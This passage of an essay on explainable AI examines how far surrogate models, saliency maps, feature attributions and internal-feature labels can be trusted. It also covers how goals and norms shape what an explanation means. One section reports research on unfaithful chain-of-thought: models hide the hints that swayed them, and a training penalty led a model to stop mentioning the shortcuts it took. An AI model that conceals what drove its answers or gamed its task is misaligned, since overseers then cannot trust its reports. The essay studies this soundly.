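A surrogate explanation needs to state the region it covers and its error there. *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher, 2022) describes how LIME builds a surrogate. LIME makes many altered copies of the applicant's file, runs the original model on each, and fits a weighted sum to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. If the sum classifies all the nearby copies as the model does, it is perfectly faithful in that neighbourhood.

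Whether a surrogate is accurate depends on the neighbourhood it is fitted to. Suppose the company changes its program so that each year of average job length adds 10 points up to four years and nothing after that. A surrogate fitted to people with short jobs will correctly give 10 points a year, but it would be wrong about someone who averages six years. A surrogate fitted to everybody would give a weight between 0 and 10, which is not what a further year is worth to anyone. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Explainability Fact Sheets*, therefore want every method to come with a statement of its scope, which may be a single prediction, a subgroup or the whole model.

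The error matters because surrogates often disagree with the models they approximate. Sullivan cites tests by Lakkaraju and colleagues in which the best method only approached 85% agreement with the black box, and LIME often did worse. "This sum matches the program in 85% of cases" can be true, but if the applicant is one of the exceptions, the sum explains a decision that the program didn't make. Even full agreement would not show that the surrogate and the model reached their answers in the same way. *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (2024) notes that most surrogates now in use lack rigorous assurances.

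An explanation by example depends on how similarity is measured. Suppose the company tells the applicant about the successful candidate most like her. One successful candidate had three years per job, degree level 3 and a test mark of 8. Another had two years, degree level 2 and a mark of 10. If the company adds up the differences in the raw features, the first is closer, with a total of 2 against 4. If it adds up the differences in points, the second is closer, with a total of 19 against 20. The company can truthfully call either one "most similar", as long as it states how it measured. Likewise, a correlational explanation that is true of one set of records may be false of another.

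Kasirzadeh's design explanations can also be true or false, but they are harder to check. The claim that the training data made the difference for Nora is true if a program trained on other data would have accepted her. To find out, the company would normally have to train that program, although it can work out the answer mathematically in a simple case, as with the mean and the median.

### Facts about the model and facts about the world

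"Her short jobs lowered her score" is a statement about the program, and it can be true even if "People with short jobs soon leave", a statement about employees, is false. Fleisher describes a program that could tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies. LIME showed that the program relied on snow, which it had learned to do because the wolves in its training data happened to stand in snow. It is therefore true that snow led the program to answer "wolf", even though snow doesn't make an animal a wolf.

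A true explanation of a model is easier to mistake for an explanation of the world when the model predicts something that people don't yet understand. Scientists often explain such models in the hope of learning about the world. Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that this inference from model to world fails even under ideal conditions. Reliability means that the model's predictions match what happens, and faithfulness means that the explanation matches the model. Improving either one doesn't establish that the model reaches its answers in the way that the world produces the outcomes.

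A variation on the hiring example shows why. Suppose everyone in the company's records has worked for exactly ten years without a break. Average years per job is then ten divided by the number of jobs, so one program could use the average, another could use the number of jobs, and both could make identical predictions about who will leave. A faithful explanation of each program would cite the figure it uses. Even if both predicted perfectly, the company would not know whether people leave because they have many contacts at other firms or because they never stayed anywhere long enough to be promoted. To find out, it would need other evidence, such as records of people who had taken breaks.

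Some philosophers, called reliabilists, hold that a good record of prediction is enough to justify belief. Oh and Jin agree, but only about the predictions themselves. If the program has always been right about who leaves, the company has a reason to believe its next forecast, but it still has no reason to believe any particular account of why people leave. Oh and Jin allow that explanations of a model can suggest hypotheses, but a scientist still needs some theory or outside evidence to tell a promising hypothesis from an accident of the training data.

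The same gap affects advice to applicants. It is true of the program that an average of 1.9 years per job would have been enough. But an applicant who has held four jobs for a year each would have to stay in her next job for five and a half years to reach that average. By then, her test mark and the company's formula might have changed. Sullivan points out that such advice depends on how the features affect one another in the world, which calls for a causal model of the applicant's situation. According to a survey by Karimi and colleagues that Sullivan cites, most methods for producing such advice don't attempt one. Sokol and Flach similarly warn that most explanations are not causal, and they want designers to tell users so.

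### Can a false simplification explain?

An explanation that says a neural network rejected an applicant by adding up points for three features is false, however well the points predict the network's decisions. Rudin concludes from this that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong". A surrogate model that matched the network on every input could replace it, so one that only explains the network must be wrong on some inputs. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) describes a dilemma, because a completely accurate explanation would be as opaque as the model and a simpler one would be partly false. Babic and Cohen (2023) call the prevailing explanation algorithms "insincere-by-design" and think they often have very little value for legislators as a result.

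Fleisher calls this the rationalization objection and reconstructs it in three steps: surrogates compute a different function from the original model, they sometimes give different answers, and an explanation with both faults probably doesn't provide much understanding. Fleisher accepts the first two steps but rejects the third because scientists constantly learn from models that have both faults.

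Philosophers call deliberate falsehoods in an explanation idealisations. The standard example is the ideal gas law, *PV* = *nRT*, which relates the pressure, volume, amount and temperature of a gas. Its usual derivation assumes that the molecules do not interact, although they do. There are more accurate equations, but a student who learns the simple law still understands something about gases. Biologists use more extreme idealisations to explain how vampire bats could evolve the habit of feeding companions that have failed to find blood. Their model assumes that the bats reproduce asexually and that there are infinitely many of them.

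Fleisher argues that LIME's falsehoods provide the same three benefits. They make the model simple enough to follow. They show what doesn't matter, as when LIME greys out the parts of a photograph that hardly affected the result. They also focus attention on the patterns people care about, such as the effect of a small change in income, by leaving out large changes that a borrower is unlikely to make. Fleisher admits that simplicity alone proves little, since anyone can invent a simple falsehood. Mittelstadt and colleagues had already noticed the same likeness to scientific models, but saw it as a reason to doubt most of these methods.

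The comparison with gases is weakest on flagging. Fleisher argues that a competent user sees at once that the zero is not literally true and takes it as a sign that the factor is negligible. A physicist will do this with the gas law, but a rejected borrower who sees a zero beside "income" will probably believe that income played no part. Sullivan similarly argues that the gas law succeeds mainly because its users know where its idealisations lie, whereas many people who receive explanations of a model don't know how machine learning works.

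Sullivan agrees with Fleisher that falsehood alone is not the problem, but wants to know which falsehoods are harmless. A Dutch model of nitrogen pollution contained a harmful one. To save computation, it treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 kilometres and nitrogen from farms as spreading much further, so it attributed too much of the pollution to farms. This distortion made a large difference to the result, whereas the gas law's distortion makes almost none under ordinary conditions. Physicists can show this by adding the interactions between molecules back in and finding that the corrections are tiny.

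On this view, which Sullivan takes from the philosopher Michael Strevens, an idealisation should distort only what makes no difference to the outcome. Sullivan proposes ways to test whether an explanation of a model meets this standard. The first is to check that the surrogate gives the same output as the model for every input. The second is to remove the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant and check that the model's decision stays the same. A weaker option is to require only that one of these conditions holds with a high enough probability. Popular feature-attribution methods fail the first test, as the 85% figure shows, and Sullivan knew of no experiment that carried out the second. Sullivan says Fleisher shows that these methods are meant to produce the right kind of idealisation, but not that they do.

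The second test is closer to what an applicant wants to know, but its result depends on the replacement value. A formula needs a value for every feature, so "removing" one means replacing its value with another. In the comparison with short-contract applicants, the applicant's job length contributed 0 to her score. If the analyst replaces her one year with the short-contract applicants' one year, nothing changes and the explanation passes. If the analyst uses the average applicant's three years, her score rises to 61 and the decision reverses. The test has to use the same reference point as the explanation, or it will reject true statements.

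Sullivan also suggests using several methods together, as chemists do with two models of chemical bonds whose assumptions are incompatible. Each method would then need to capture only part of the model's behaviour. This might suit an engineer checking a system, but nobody has a good rule for combining methods that conflict, and several explanations at once can confuse people.

Much of the dispute depends on how a surrogate is interpreted. It is false as a description of how the network calculates, and on Kasirzadeh's account it would not count as an explanation. But it can be true as a description of the network's behaviour. For example, it may show that for applicants like this one, the score falls by about 10 points for each year less per job, with an error of a certain size. That answers a why-question because it identifies something that made a difference. Such statements can provide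 real understanding, as Fleisher argues, but the critics are right that a company misleads people if it presents them as the program's reasoning.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* requires people to know where an explanation departs from the truth, but it isn't obvious how they could know this for a network too complex to follow. Fleisher replies that scientists face much the same problem when they model bats and the climate, and that people should judge surrogates as they judge other scientific models, partly by how well they predict. An analyst with access to a hiring program has one advantage over a biologist, because the analyst can run the program on as many invented applicants as they like and count how often the surrogate mispredicts its decision.

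## How can one check that an offered explanation is true?

Counting wrong predictions is a good way to check a surrogate, because a surrogate makes predictions. This does not work for a heatmap over a photograph or a sentence such as "Your short jobs counted against you," because neither makes predictions. Asking people who know the subject whether such explanations look right only measures how convincing the explanations are.

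### Convincing and accurate

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how well it matches the model. One of their examples is a system that attaches a text generator to a model. The generator was trained on reasons that people wrote, so it produces reasons like theirs, but nothing guarantees that these match what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg worry that a judge could read such a reason beside a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and assume that the model based its prediction on it.

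They reject human judgement as a test of faithfulness because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and wouldn't need an explanation. They also reject tests that score explanations against answers supplied by people, because those answers reflect people's ideas of what the model ought to do. For example, a zoologist would probably mark "snow" as a bad explanation of how the program told wolves from huskies, but it was the true one.

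Another common test is whether people do better at a task when they get explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system whose heatmaps highlight random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users find the first kind of heatmap more convincing, so they trust the right answers more often and their results improve, even though every heatmap is false.

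People can check an explanation when they already know the right answer, for instance because they built a fault into the model themselves. Several of the better tests work this way. Most other tests infer faithfulness from the model's behaviour, and each relies on an assumption about how that behaviour relates to the model's reasoning. Some researchers assume that two models with the same predictions reason in the same way, so a method must be wrong if it explains them differently. But the hiring programs based on average job length and on number of jobs made identical predictions, and a faithful method should explain them differently. Other researchers delete the words that an explanation ranks highest and check whether the decision changes. This assumes that each word contributes independently. If a film review contains both "awful" and "dreadful", and either is enough for a program to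 classify it as negative, deleting one does not change the decision even though the program used it.

Jacovi and Goldberg apply the same scepticism to models that are supposed to need no separate explanation, such as those Rudin recommends. They cite attention, a mechanism in language networks that gives some words more weight than others. Some researchers treated these weights as a built-in explanation until others questioned whether they were faithful. The warning is important for a large model with only one readable part, though it matters little for a formula with three terms.

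Critics can usually find some input on which an explanation method fails, so Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to measure how faithful the method is for a particular task or range of inputs.

### Scrambling the network

An explanation of a network should at least depend on the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps do. The simplest kind of map shows the gradient, which is how much the output would change if a given pixel changed slightly. A variant called guided backpropagation sets negative values to zero as it works backwards through the network.

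"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" describes two tests for maps that are meant to show which parts of a picture influenced a network's output. The first test replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputes the map for the same picture at each stage. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that depends on it should change. The second test shuffles the labels on the training pictures and trains a new network on them. The new network could memorise the shuffled labels with over 95% accuracy, but it did no better than guessing on new pictures. If diagnoses were assigned to medical scans at random and a map stayed the same, it could not explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

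Gradient maps and maps from a method called GradCAM changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation and a version of GradCAM that uses it gave almost the same maps however many layers the researchers scrambled. These maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using a trained model. People had found the maps convincing because an outline of a bird looks like a sensible explanation of the answer "bird".

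Integrated Gradients, a widely used attribution method, produced maps in which the bird was still visible after the researchers had scrambled several blocks of layers, and the ranking of pixels by size of contribution stayed fairly similar. But when they took into account whether each pixel counted for or against the answer, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as they scrambled the top layers. The method multiplies the gradient by the picture, so the bird remains visible in the map even when the gradient is meaningless, and a person looking at the map would miss the change of sign.

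Later studies support part of this result and question part of it. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the test and found that every method that left the gradients unmodified was sensitive to the weights. It also suggested that scrambling the weights may make the network's function less smooth, which adds noise to the gradients. A map might then change partly because it is noisier.

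*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of such a test depends on the images used. Its experiments used images with more than one object, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape, which gave researchers a better idea of what a correct map should show. Guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and its maps for trained networks differed from those for a random network, so it passed the kind of test it had failed in 2018. When an image contains only one object, a map of its outline may look much the same whatever the network has learned.

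Researchers still use the original test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new image model, found that the maps changed a lot, and took this to suggest that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". The test does not justify that conclusion, because a program that used a network's weights to generate random speckles would also produce a new map whenever the weights changed. Adebayo and colleagues proposed their tests to reject unsuitable methods before using them, and a method that passes could still be wrong.

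### Comparing methods with one another

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two said they almost always ran several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 of the 25 had often found that the methods disagreed. One interviewee had seen a past bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal under one method and against it under another.

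Nearly all of them thought the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable, so they looked at which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. Krishna and colleagues turned these comparisons into measures. Two invented explanations for one job applicant show how the measures differ.

| Rank | One method | Another method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Job length (lowered score) | Job length (raised score) |
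| 2 | Test mark (raised score) | Degree (raised score) |
| 3 | Degree (raised score) | Age (lowered score) |

Two of the three features appear in both lists, so feature agreement is 2/3. Only job length has the same rank in both, so rank agreement is 1/3. Only the degree has the same sign, so sign agreement is also 1/3. No feature matches in both rank and sign, so signed rank agreement is 0. A company could describe the methods as mostly agreeing or completely disagreeing, depending on which measure it chose.

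Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on defendants' records, loan applications, news articles and photographs. The defendants' records have only seven features, yet for a neural network trained on them, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. On news articles, most pairs agreed on the rank of fewer than one in ten of the top words. On photographs, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely when they scored whole patches of an image (rank correlation 0.90), but two gradient-based methods that scored single pixels were almost uncorrelated (0.001).

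These figures don't show how many of the explanations were false, since some of the methods were making different comparisons. Agreement between methods doesn't prove that their explanations are true either. The gradient method and SmoothGrad agreed strongly throughout the tests on defendants' records, but SmoothGrad is the gradient averaged over slightly altered copies of the input, so their agreement is little evidence that either is right.

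When researchers showed conflicting explanations to people who worked with explanation methods, in 86% of responses the participants either applied an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do. When the disagreement included the study's version of SHAP, participants chose it 66.7% of the time.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them, with a setting for how much agreement the engineer wants. This may be worthwhile if it produces a simpler model. But once an engineer has trained a model to make two methods agree, their agreement is poor evidence that either is right.

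### What an attribution can't show

People often use attributions to predict what would happen if an input changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that for many models these predictions can be no better than guesses. For example, if an attribution shows that job length lowered an applicant's score by 20 points, staying longer in the job might not raise it.

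The proof covers methods with two properties. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the output and the average output for the reference cases:

Σ φⱼ = *f*(*x*) − average of *f*(*X*) over the reference cases

Here φⱼ is the attribution for feature *j*, *x* is the applicant and *X* is a reference case. A method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the attribution its own function would get alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties, which are usually considered strengths.

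An attribution can be true without showing which way the score would move if the feature changed. Suppose a score depends only on an applicant's average years per job. The applicant averages one year, and the reference point is three years. Program A gives 10 points per year, so the applicant scores 10 and the reference case scores 30. Program B starts at 15 points for zero years, falls by 5 points a year until two years, and then rises by 25 points a year, which produces the same two scores. Any complete method must therefore give job length an attribution of −20 under both programs. But if the applicant averaged six months more, the score would rise to 15 under Program A and fall to 7.5 under Program B.

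Bilodeau and colleagues show that this is always possible if the model can bend often enough and some reference cases lie outside the neighbourhood of interest. For any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution, there is a model with both. They state the result in terms of a user who has to decide between two possible behaviours, such as a rising and a falling score. Sensitivity is the chance that the user detects a falling score when there is one, and specificity is the chance that the user avoids a false alarm when the score is rising. Both refer to the worst case among the possible models. If the user sees only the attributions, then

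specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Someone who ignores the model and flips a coin has 0.5 for each, which already reaches this limit.

The theorem doesn't apply to weighted sums, for which attributions correctly indicate the direction of change. It also concerns the worst case, which trained networks might not reach. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They took 20 test examples, varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, and recorded how the output changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at finding both the direction of change and which features mattered locally. Simpler methods such as the gradient sometimes did better on tables of data, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

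This mistake can have serious consequences. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study in which researchers analyzing clinical trials took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the measured survival benefit. By the theorem, a value near zero does not support that conclusion without further assumptions.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) finds that attribution can also fail on much simpler functions if a single group of features is correlated, which it argues is more surprising than a failure on complicated functions. It proposes attributing the output to groups of features instead of to each feature separately. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. For the applicant above, an analyst with access to the program would enter 1.1 years, 1.2 years and so on, and read off the scores.

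### When the model writes its own explanation

Many current language models are trained to write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. These steps offer a readable and often persuasive explanation, but a model that learned from human writing can produce persuasive reasoning whether or not it describes what determined the answer.

One test is to add a possible influence on a model's answer and check whether its explanation mentions it. Researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular option, such as a remark that the user favours it. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably made the difference, so a faithful explanation should mention it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) used six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet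 mentioned the hints that had influenced it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so readers can't treat detail as a sign that an explanation is faithful.

Young repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights, several of them released in late 2025 or early 2026. The test used 300 questions from a broad academic test and 198 in graduate-level science. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 of 41,832 runs. The rate at which they acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. The rate also varied with the type of hint, and was among the lowest, at 53.9%, when the hint was a user's opinion.

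A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but in only about 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this to suggest that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it. Final answers may instead omit the hint because they are short and leave out most of what came before. In either case, someone who sees only the final answer usually isn't told about the hint.

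These rates also depend on how researchers decide whether a text acknowledges a hint. Young classified the same 10,276 cases with three methods, and the rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints based on a user's opinion, agreement between two of the methods was as low as 0.06, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A chain of thought might repeat the user's suggestion without saying that it affected the answer, which could reasonably be classified either way. The higher rates in Young's study could therefore partly reflect a more generous definition of acknowledgment, and they don't prove that newer models are more honest than those Chen and colleagues tested.

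Planted hints are artificial, but similar failures occur without them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that give the same answer to logically contradictory questions and support it with different reasoning each time. For example, a model might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when the rivers are swapped. Each chain of thought may look fine by itself, but at least one reaches a false conclusion. A general tendency to answer yes may explain both answers better than the facts about the rivers do. Models trained to reason at length did better but were still not entirely faithful.

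Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that a chain of thought may help people detect dangerous behaviour even if it doesn't fully match the model's computation. A monitor only needs the text to contain warning signs often enough. Someone who wants to know why a model rejected their application needs more, because the text may omit the factor that decided the outcome.

Training can also make written reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts, meaning earning a high score without properly doing the task, accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning,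 which would have looked like an improvement to anyone who read only that text. But signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

This run was small and not part of any production model. Google compared it with a similar run in which the reasoning was no longer an input to the penalty, and the model in that run kept mentioning shortcuts at a roughly constant rate. The penalty therefore probably caused the model to stop mentioning them in the first run. A company that trains a model to write reasoning its customers like could cause the same problem without noticing. Some models can also control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng observed in October 2026 that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older model, still had more of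 this control than any current one.

### Labels for what happens inside a network

Researchers can also examine a network's internal activity without having to trust what it writes. They look for internal features, which are patterns of activity that recur across many inputs, unlike the measured inputs that "feature" has meant so far. Whether a pattern is active on a certain text is a fact that anyone with access can record. What the pattern causes is also a fact, which researchers can find out by strengthening or weakening the pattern and watching the output. Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) with a pattern that was active when Claude 3 Sonnet processed references to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they set it to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge.

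The label "Golden Gate Bridge" is an interpretation of these facts. Researchers usually choose a label by looking for what the inputs that activate a pattern most strongly have in common. The label can be wrong if the collection of inputs is narrow. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) reports that a single unit could seem to represent one simple concept in one collection of sentences and a different concept in another.

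A label needs at least two tests, because it can correctly describe when a pattern is active without describing what the pattern does. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang and colleagues (2023) examined labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They checked whether each neuron was active on all the texts that fitted its label and on no others. They also intervened on the neurons to see whether this changed how the model handled the labelled concept. Even the labels with the highest confidence scores had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect of the kind the labels implied. A label such as "dishonesty" would need to pass both tests before an auditor could use it to say that a model was lying.

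Even when an explanation of a mechanism has been carefully tested, other explanations may fit the same results. Suppose a program offers an interview to anyone who meets exactly one of two conditions. It could check that the applicant meets at least one and then that they don't meet both. Or it could check for the first without the second, and then for the second without the first. Both procedures give the same result for every applicant, so no number of test cases could distinguish them. Looking inside the program should help, but it may not be enough to determine which procedure the program uses.

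In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) tested whether more than one explanation can fit the same network, using networks small enough to list every candidate. They found several circuits, or subsets of the network's parts, that could each reproduce the behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. When they started from candidate algorithms instead, more than one matched the network's internal activity under the usual causal tests. Large networks might be different, but nobody can list every candidate for them, so researchers who find one good explanation usually don't know how many others would fit.

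Méloux and colleagues suggest that a unique explanation may not be necessary if the aim is to predict and control a network. An engineer who wants to remove a behaviour can use any circuit that responds to intervention as expected. But if the engineer tells an auditor that the network uses one procedure rather than another, checking that claim requires a test on which the two procedures would give different results.

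## How do goals and norms shape what an audience takes an explanation to mean?

An engineer and an auditor may agree that an explanation has passed every test and still take it to mean different things. Kasirzadeh traces such differences to the goals, norms and other assumptions people already hold, but focuses mostly on whether these lead people to accept an explanation. These assumptions can also change what people think the explanation means. A reader's goal affects which question they think it answers, their knowledge affects what they think its words and numbers refer to, and their norms affect which of several true causes they see as "the" cause.

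### Six roles around a system

Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, argue that it makes little sense to call a system interpretable without saying to whom. They define an explanation as information a system provides about the cause of and reason for a decision, and an interpretation as "the understanding gained by an agent with regard to the cause" when the agent receives an explanation. This second definition is narrower than Kasirzadeh's sense of the word, which also covers whether people approve of what they have understood. It also seems to exclude misreadings, since someone who draws a false conclusion hasn't gained any understanding. But people still act on misreadings, so these should count as interpretations too.

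Tomsett and colleagues distinguish six roles people can have around a system. Creators own or build the system. Operators give it inputs and receive its outputs, and executors make decisions with its help. Decision-subjects are the people those decisions affect, data-subjects are the people whose records trained the system, and examiners audit or investigate it. At a bank, the employee who tells a customer about a refused loan is an operator, while the senior staff who set the lending rules are executors. A driver using a route-planning app is operator, executor and decision-subject at once. Some cases are harder to classify, and the team disagreed among themselves about whether the doctor or the patient is the executor when a program recommends a treatment.

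Creators typically want to improve the system, executors want to make good decisions, and decision-subjects may want to change or challenge a decision. These goals can conflict, for instance when a lender worries that applicants who understand its model will game it. People in the same role can still have different goals. One rejected applicant may plan to apply again while another plans to sue, so they will look for different things in the same rejection letter. Tomsett and colleagues worked out the roles by discussing scenarios and did not test how people in each role read explanations.

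### Rejected rather than what?

Goals affect meaning mainly by supplying a contrast. "Why was I rejected?" can mean "Why was I rejected rather than interviewed?" or "Why was I rejected when that other candidate wasn't?" An answer to "Why P rather than Q?" has to cite something that made the difference between P and Q, so the same facts can answer one question about the rejection and not the other.

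For example, the applicant who averaged one year per job scored 41, and the company required 50. If she wants to know why she was rejected rather than interviewed, the answer is her average time per job, because it was the only feature that could have changed the result by itself.

She may instead want to know why a particular candidate did better. One successful candidate had the same degree and test mark but averaged three years per job. That candidate scored 61, and job length accounts for the whole 20-point gap. Another successful candidate scored exactly 50, with an average of two years per job, a lower degree and full marks in the test. Compared with this candidate, she lost 10 points on job length and 4 on the test, and gained 5 on her degree. Her test mark therefore helps explain why the second candidate did better, but not why the first did.

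Other contrasts concern the design of the program. Kasirzadeh lists some that Nora might have in mind, such as why the company chose this learning algorithm rather than one more favourable to her, or these settings rather than others. Even an accurate list of her features can't answer such questions. If she has one in mind, she may take the list as an evasion.

A fixed format makes it more likely that people will read meaning into what an explanation leaves out. Sokol and Flach give the example of a system that always reports the most significant factors for and against a prediction, even when the user wants to know about a different feature. An applicant who suspects that her age counted against her can't tell from a list of other factors whether it did. She might take the omission to mean that age had no effect, or that the company is hiding something. If the system were interactive, she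 could ask about age directly.

### What the words and numbers refer to

Sokol and Flach want designers to state what background knowledge an explanation requires, and whether that knowledge is about machine learning or the subject matter. A doctor and a patient's family, for example, need different explanations of the same diagnosis.

A reader who lacks either sort of knowledge can misread an explanation. Suppose the company tells the applicant that job length lowered her score by 20 points. She might take "job length" to mean the time she spent in her last job, although the program averages over all her jobs. If her last job was her longest, she may think the company has misread her file. She might also think that she missed an interview by 20 points and would have needed two more years per job. But the 20 points measure her distance from the average applicant. She was 9 points short of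 an interview, so 0.9 more years per job would have been enough.

The developer who wrote the program wouldn't make these mistakes but could make a different one. In some trades, employers hire people for a single project and let them go when it ends. A developer who doesn't know this may take an average of one year per job to mean that the applicant keeps quitting. The applicant knows that her contracts ended, so she understands this feature better than the developer who put it in the formula.

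### Which cause looks like "the" cause

Most events have many causes, and people usually mention only one or two. Knobe and Fraser (2008), in *Causal judgment and moral judgment*, used a story about a university philosophy department to test how people choose among causes. The receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. Both groups take pens anyway, although the receptionist keeps sending reminders of the rule. One Monday, Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen. Later that day, the receptionist needs to write down an important message and has no pens left.

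Each participant rated one statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average rating was 5.2 for "Professor Smith caused the problem" and 2.8 for "The administrative assistant caused the problem". Yet both had taken a pen from the desk, and the receptionist would have had one if either hadn't. Professors and administrative assistants both usually take pens, so the professor's behaviour wasn't unusual either, and the obvious difference is that he broke a rule.

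Hitchcock and Knobe (2009), in *Cause and Norm*, explain this result by how people imagine alternatives. When something abnormal happens, people tend to imagine something more normal in its place, and they call the abnormal event a cause if the outcome would then have been different. They are much less likely to imagine a normal event replaced by an abnormal one, so they may never consider what would have happened if the assistant had not taken a pen. For example, in an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky, participants read about a man who died in a road accident on his way home. They tended to wish he had left work at his regular time in the version where he left early, and that he had taken his regular route in the version where he took an unusual one.

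To test whether participants were just blaming the professor, Hitchcock and Knobe gave 3,422 people stories in which somebody or something violates a norm but nobody is to blame for the outcome. In one story, an intern needs signatures from a pharmacist and a doctor before giving a patient a drug. The pharmacist signs after checking the stock. The doctor signs even though hospital policy forbids this use of the drug because of its side effects, and the patient recovers. On average, participants rated the statement that the doctor's decision caused the recovery 3.9 out of 7, and the same statement about the pharmacist 2.5. In another story, only a black wire is supposed to touch a machine's battery, but a red wire touches it at the same time and the machine short-circuits. Participants rated the red wire 4.9 as the cause and the black wire 2.7.

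In these experiments, the norms are part of the story. For explanations of AI decisions, it matters more whether people whose own norms differ judge the same event differently. Hitchcock and Knobe cite one such experiment, in which supporters and opponents of abortion rights made different causal judgements about acts intended to bring about the death of a fetus.

Hitchcock and Knobe think this way of choosing causes is useful because it generally directs people to what they would do best to change. They imagine a journal reviewer who rejects a philosophy paper because it uses the word "and" more than three times on a page. It would be silly for the writers to avoid "and" in all their future papers, since few reviewers care, so they should hope for a different reviewer. This reasoning may fail for a hiring program, which applies the same rule to every applicant, however strange the rule is.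 An applicant who blames a strange rule for her rejection may be right to complain, but she will have to satisfy it if she reapplies before it changes.

### What people regard as normal

"Normal" can mean usual or proper, and people seem to combine the two. Bear and Knobe (2017), in *Normality*, asked 92 people about 20 quantities, such as the hours of television a person watches in a day. About a third estimated the average amount, another third gave the ideal amount, and the rest said what amount was normal. For television, the mean answers were 4.00 hours for the average, 2.34 for the ideal and 3.03 for the normal amount. The normal amount fell between the other two for 70% of the quantities. One exception was how late doctors are for appointments, where the average and normal delays were both put at 18 minutes and the ideal at 4.

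Another of their experiments used an invented hunting tool called a stagnar, so that participants would have no earlier beliefs about it. The researchers showed 302 people pictures of 100 stagnars of different lengths, each with a grade for how well it worked. They varied the average length and the best length separately. When participants adjusted a picture to show a normal stagnar, both the average and the best length influenced the result. Participants asked to show an average stagnar did not shift their answers towards the best length, so those asked for a normal one had probably not just misremembered the average.

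This paper's four studies measure what people regard as normal. Kasirzadeh cites the paper as evidence that norms influence causal judgements, but that connection comes from work such as Hitchcock and Knobe's.

The studies bear more directly on the wording of explanations, because words like "short", "low" and "many" depend on a standard. Bear and Knobe describe an experiment by Egré and Cova in which participants were told that half of the children in a fire had died and half had survived. Participants agreed more readily that "many children died" than that "many children survived". In their own study, Bear and Knobe estimated the point at which people start to call an amount large. For television, that point was 3.83 hours a day, slightly below what people believed to be the average. The ideal influenced judgments of "large" much less than it influenced judgments of "normal".

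If the company tells the applicant that her jobs were short, a manager who thinks good employees stay for five years will find this true. The applicant may find it false if everyone in her trade moves once a year. They agree on how long she stayed but not on what counts as short. The company could avoid the problem by saying, "You averaged one year per job, and the average applicant stayed three years."

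### Do people read "cause" as "responsible"?

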